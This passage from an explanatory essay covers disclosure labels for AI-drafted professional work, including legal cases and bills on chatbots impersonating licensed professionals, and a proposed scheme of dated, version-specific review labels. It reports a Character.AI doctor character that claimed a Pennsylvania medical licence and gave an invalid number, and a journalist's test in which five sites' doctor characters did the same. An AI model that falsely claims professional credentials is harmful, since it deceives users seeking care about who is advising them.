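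The exemption does not define "reviewed", require the provider to open the patient's chart, or require the clinic to keep a record. It also does not require the provider to know the subject, so a physiotherapist could apparently review a message about chemotherapy. California's rule for insurers, by contrast, requires competence in the specific clinical issues. The exemption does not specify when the review must happen either. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) takes it to mean before the clinic sends the message, which is the only reading that protects the patient.

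The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, which is probably its main benefit, but also a reason to have it read quickly. Under this law, the doctors in the patient-message experiment who sent dangerous AI drafts unedited could have left off the disclaimer, provided they had read the drafts. A clinic that wants a missing disclaimer to indicate careful review should record who read each message, when, and whether they looked at the chart.

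### False claims of professional standing

Some companies present the AI itself as the professional. DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. The FTC described the restriction as covering claims about replacing any professional service.

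A company with good enough tests might truthfully advertise that its AI drafts letters as well as a lawyer does, but whatever the test results, it can truthfully tell a customer that a lawyer reviewed her letter only if a lawyer did.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a more specific falsehood, a chatbot's alleged claim to be licensed in the state. The company runs Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. One character, "Emilie", was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, alleges that when an investigator told the chatbot he felt sad, empty and tired, it mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it had a Pennsylvania licence, it said it did and gave a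 number that was not a valid medical licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The state wants the court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. The suit was still pending on 18 August, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026). In November, Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) described it as the first case in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising without authorisation.

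White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports the same problem at other companies. A journalist tried doctor characters on five companion and role-playing sites, and all of them gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when asked. The journalist chose or described a doctor each time, so the test does not show how often users come across such claims by accident.

New York's legislature considered a broader remedy in Senate Bill S7263. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argued that pretending to hold a licence is a crime for a person and should be treated the same way for a chatbot. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) explains that the original bill would also have barred chatbots from giving any substantive advice that the law reserves for licensed people, and would have let users sue for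 damages. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) quotes critics who called it protectionist and compared it to removing law books from libraries. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot with an invented bar number is a real consumer problem, but objected that the bill reached far beyond impersonation.

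The amended bill, S7263A, addresses much of this criticism. Its Assembly companion, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would forbid operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards.

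S7263A has not become law. Mondaq reported that it passed the Senate on 26 May 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows only an amendment that day. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and LegiScan shows no later action. If it does not pass by the end of December, when the two-year session closes, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Other rules restrict the use of professional titles. Oregon bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a professional nursing title, according to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI tools from using titles, letters after a name or phrases that imply clinical authority, according to Hooper Lundy's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*. OpenAI's policies also ban implying that an AI system holds professional credentials.

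### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Character Technologies says its characters are fictional. Its spokesperson told Engadget (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*) that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that users should treat what a character says as fiction and not rely on it for professional advice. On this view, someone who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Nobody prosecutes an actor for playing a surgeon, and a court that ignored context could make it risky to include a doctor in any interactive story.

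Context does matter, but an actor does not ask viewers about their own depression and then offer them an assessment. What the chatbot says can also undermine the disclaimer. A user who asks for a licence number is trying to find out whether the doctor is real, which is the doubt the disclaimer raises, and the chatbot gives him a specific, false answer.

Pennsylvania may also not need to show that a patient relied on what the chatbot said, because its statute lets the state stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was harmed. National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) concludes that, if the court accepts the state's theory, disclaimers may not be enough for products that let chatbots claim credentials. The company's better defence seems to be that a character in a labelled fiction doesn't hold itself out as a doctor.

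New York's S7263A would require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI chatbot, but would not let operators use that notice as a defence. This combination is sensible because the notice gives users useful information, while operators, unlike users, can stop their chatbots from inventing licence numbers.

A general warning that AI output may be inaccurate is true and may make some people more careful, but it cannot correct a specific false claim. If a company sells the tenant an appeal headed "reviewed by a licensed attorney" that no attorney has seen, the heading is false even if a line at the bottom says "AI can make mistakes." ChatGPT already displays such a warning. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to display one. She objected that the bill would also have covered artistic work that nobody expects to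 be factual, and might have violated free-speech protections, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

### What a truthful label contains

The word "reviewed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. In American accounting, a "review" is also a formal service in which an accountant mainly asks questions about a private company's financial statements and looks for figures that don't make sense. It gives less assurance than an audit. A firm that stamps "reviewed" on AI-written statements after a quick read could therefore be claiming a formal service it never performed.

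A label on the tenant's appeal could read:

> M. Alvarez, a benefits adviser with nine years' experience who is not a lawyer, reviewed version 3 on 14 September 2026 at 15:20. Alvarez checked all 60 pages of the file, the appeal deadline, every date and quotation, and the regulations cited, but did not check whether the hospital sent its complete records.

Naming the reviewer gives the tenant and the office someone to ask. "Our legal team" would not, and everyone on that team could have assumed that a colleague had read the draft. The stated qualification has to be relevant, since "reviewed by a professional" would be true even if the reviewer were an architect. Alvarez's label also says that she is not a lawyer, because a tenant may otherwise assume that anyone who reviews legal papers is one.

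When people describe a review, they are most likely to leave out its scope. If Alvarez had checked only the dates and quotations, "reviewed" would still be true in a sense, but the tenant would probably think that someone had also considered whether her argument was any good. Saying what nobody checked can also help the tenant, because she may know that she visited a second hospital whose records are missing from the file.

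An office doesn't have to print the full label, with its list of unchecked points, on the appeal it sends to the agency. An opponent might use that list against the office, and the agency needs to know only who represents the tenant. The tenant should receive the full label, and the office should keep a copy with its notes, some of which may be privileged. Other internal copies can carry a short label such as "Reviewed by M. Alvarez, 14 September" if a reader can look up the full entry.

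A label that states what the reviewer checked doesn't guarantee a good review. Alvarez could write that she checked all 60 pages after glancing at ten. But a specific false statement is easier to disprove than a vague one. The office can ask her what is on page 43 and compare the label with its access records.

### Later edits

At 16:00 on the same day, a colleague asks the AI to shorten the appeal to two pages. The AI replaces "I reported my new income on 3 June, and the agency stamped my letter on 5 June" in version 3 with "I reported my new income in June" in version 4. If the tenant had to report the change by 10 June, the edit has removed the proof that she did so on time. The file still carries Alvarez's label, which was true at 15:20 but is now false because Alvarez has never seen version 4.

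She doesn't need to repeat the full check. Software can show her the differences between the two versions, which she can read in a few minutes. She should also check that the remaining argument is still sound, because the AI may have cut a fact that a later paragraph depends on. Then she can put a new dated label on version 4 or return to version 3.

Engineers can make this partly automatic. The Florida Administrative Code requires a digital signature on sealed work to become invalid if any data in the document changes. An office can do much the same by signing the final PDF digitally or by recording its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if even one comma does. Neither method distinguishes a harmless edit from a disastrous one, so correcting the tenant's postcode would also cancel the label. Cancelling it only after a material change would be more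 convenient, but someone would have to decide what is material and could misjudge it, as the colleague who shortened the appeal presumably did in thinking that the change was only about length.

New versions can also appear without anyone editing the original. If AI translates the reviewed appeal into Spanish for the tenant, Alvarez's label does not cover the translation unless she reads Spanish and has checked it. The same applies to an AI summary of a reviewed report, or to a paragraph that someone copies into another letter. Similarly, when an engineer emails a copy without its seal, the Alabama Administrative Code requires a note saying who sealed the original and when, and that the copy "should not be considered a certified document".

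### Five status labels

An office could manage with five labels. Each one applies to a single version and carries a date.

| Label | What it means | Who may apply it |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, not reviewed | AI wrote or changed the text, and nobody has checked this version | Anyone, or the software automatically |
| Facts checked | A named person compared the listed facts with the sources but did not judge the advice or conclusions | The person who checked them, who needs no licence |
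| Professionally reviewed | A qualified person carried out a meaningful review of the stated points | Only the reviewer |
| Approved for a stated use | A named person with the authority to do so allowed that use, such as sending the document to the tenant | Only the person who allowed it |
| Signed off | A named person has taken responsibility for the final version | Only that person, with a licence where the law requires one |

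"Approved" is the easiest of these to misuse, because it can mean either that someone examined a document or only that they let it go out. A manager may reasonably approve a notice of new opening hours without any professional review. She may also approve the tenant's appeal, relying on Alvarez's review. The label should then name both Alvarez and the manager, so that nobody mistakes the manager's permission for a second review.

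The office's sign-off is also separate from the signature on the appeal. The tenant may sign the appeal herself, while the sign-off records who at the office is responsible to her for the quality of the work.

Software may lower a document's status but never raise it. If an AI edits a signed-off appeal, the system should change the label to "AI draft, not reviewed" and keep the earlier entries in the record. A second AI model may check the citations, and the office may note that it did, but the status stays the same until a person has checked the text. The office can enforce this by letting agents edit documents but not the status field, and by requiring reviewers to log in under their own names.

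Accurate labels will be inconvenient for a busy office. After a Friday clinic, most of the appeals may still be labeled "AI draft, not reviewed" or "facts checked", and if the office uses Claude, Anthropic's policy does not let it give them to the tenants before qualified review. But the labels also let a manager see how many appeals are waiting, and then look for more reviewers or put the most urgent deadlines first.
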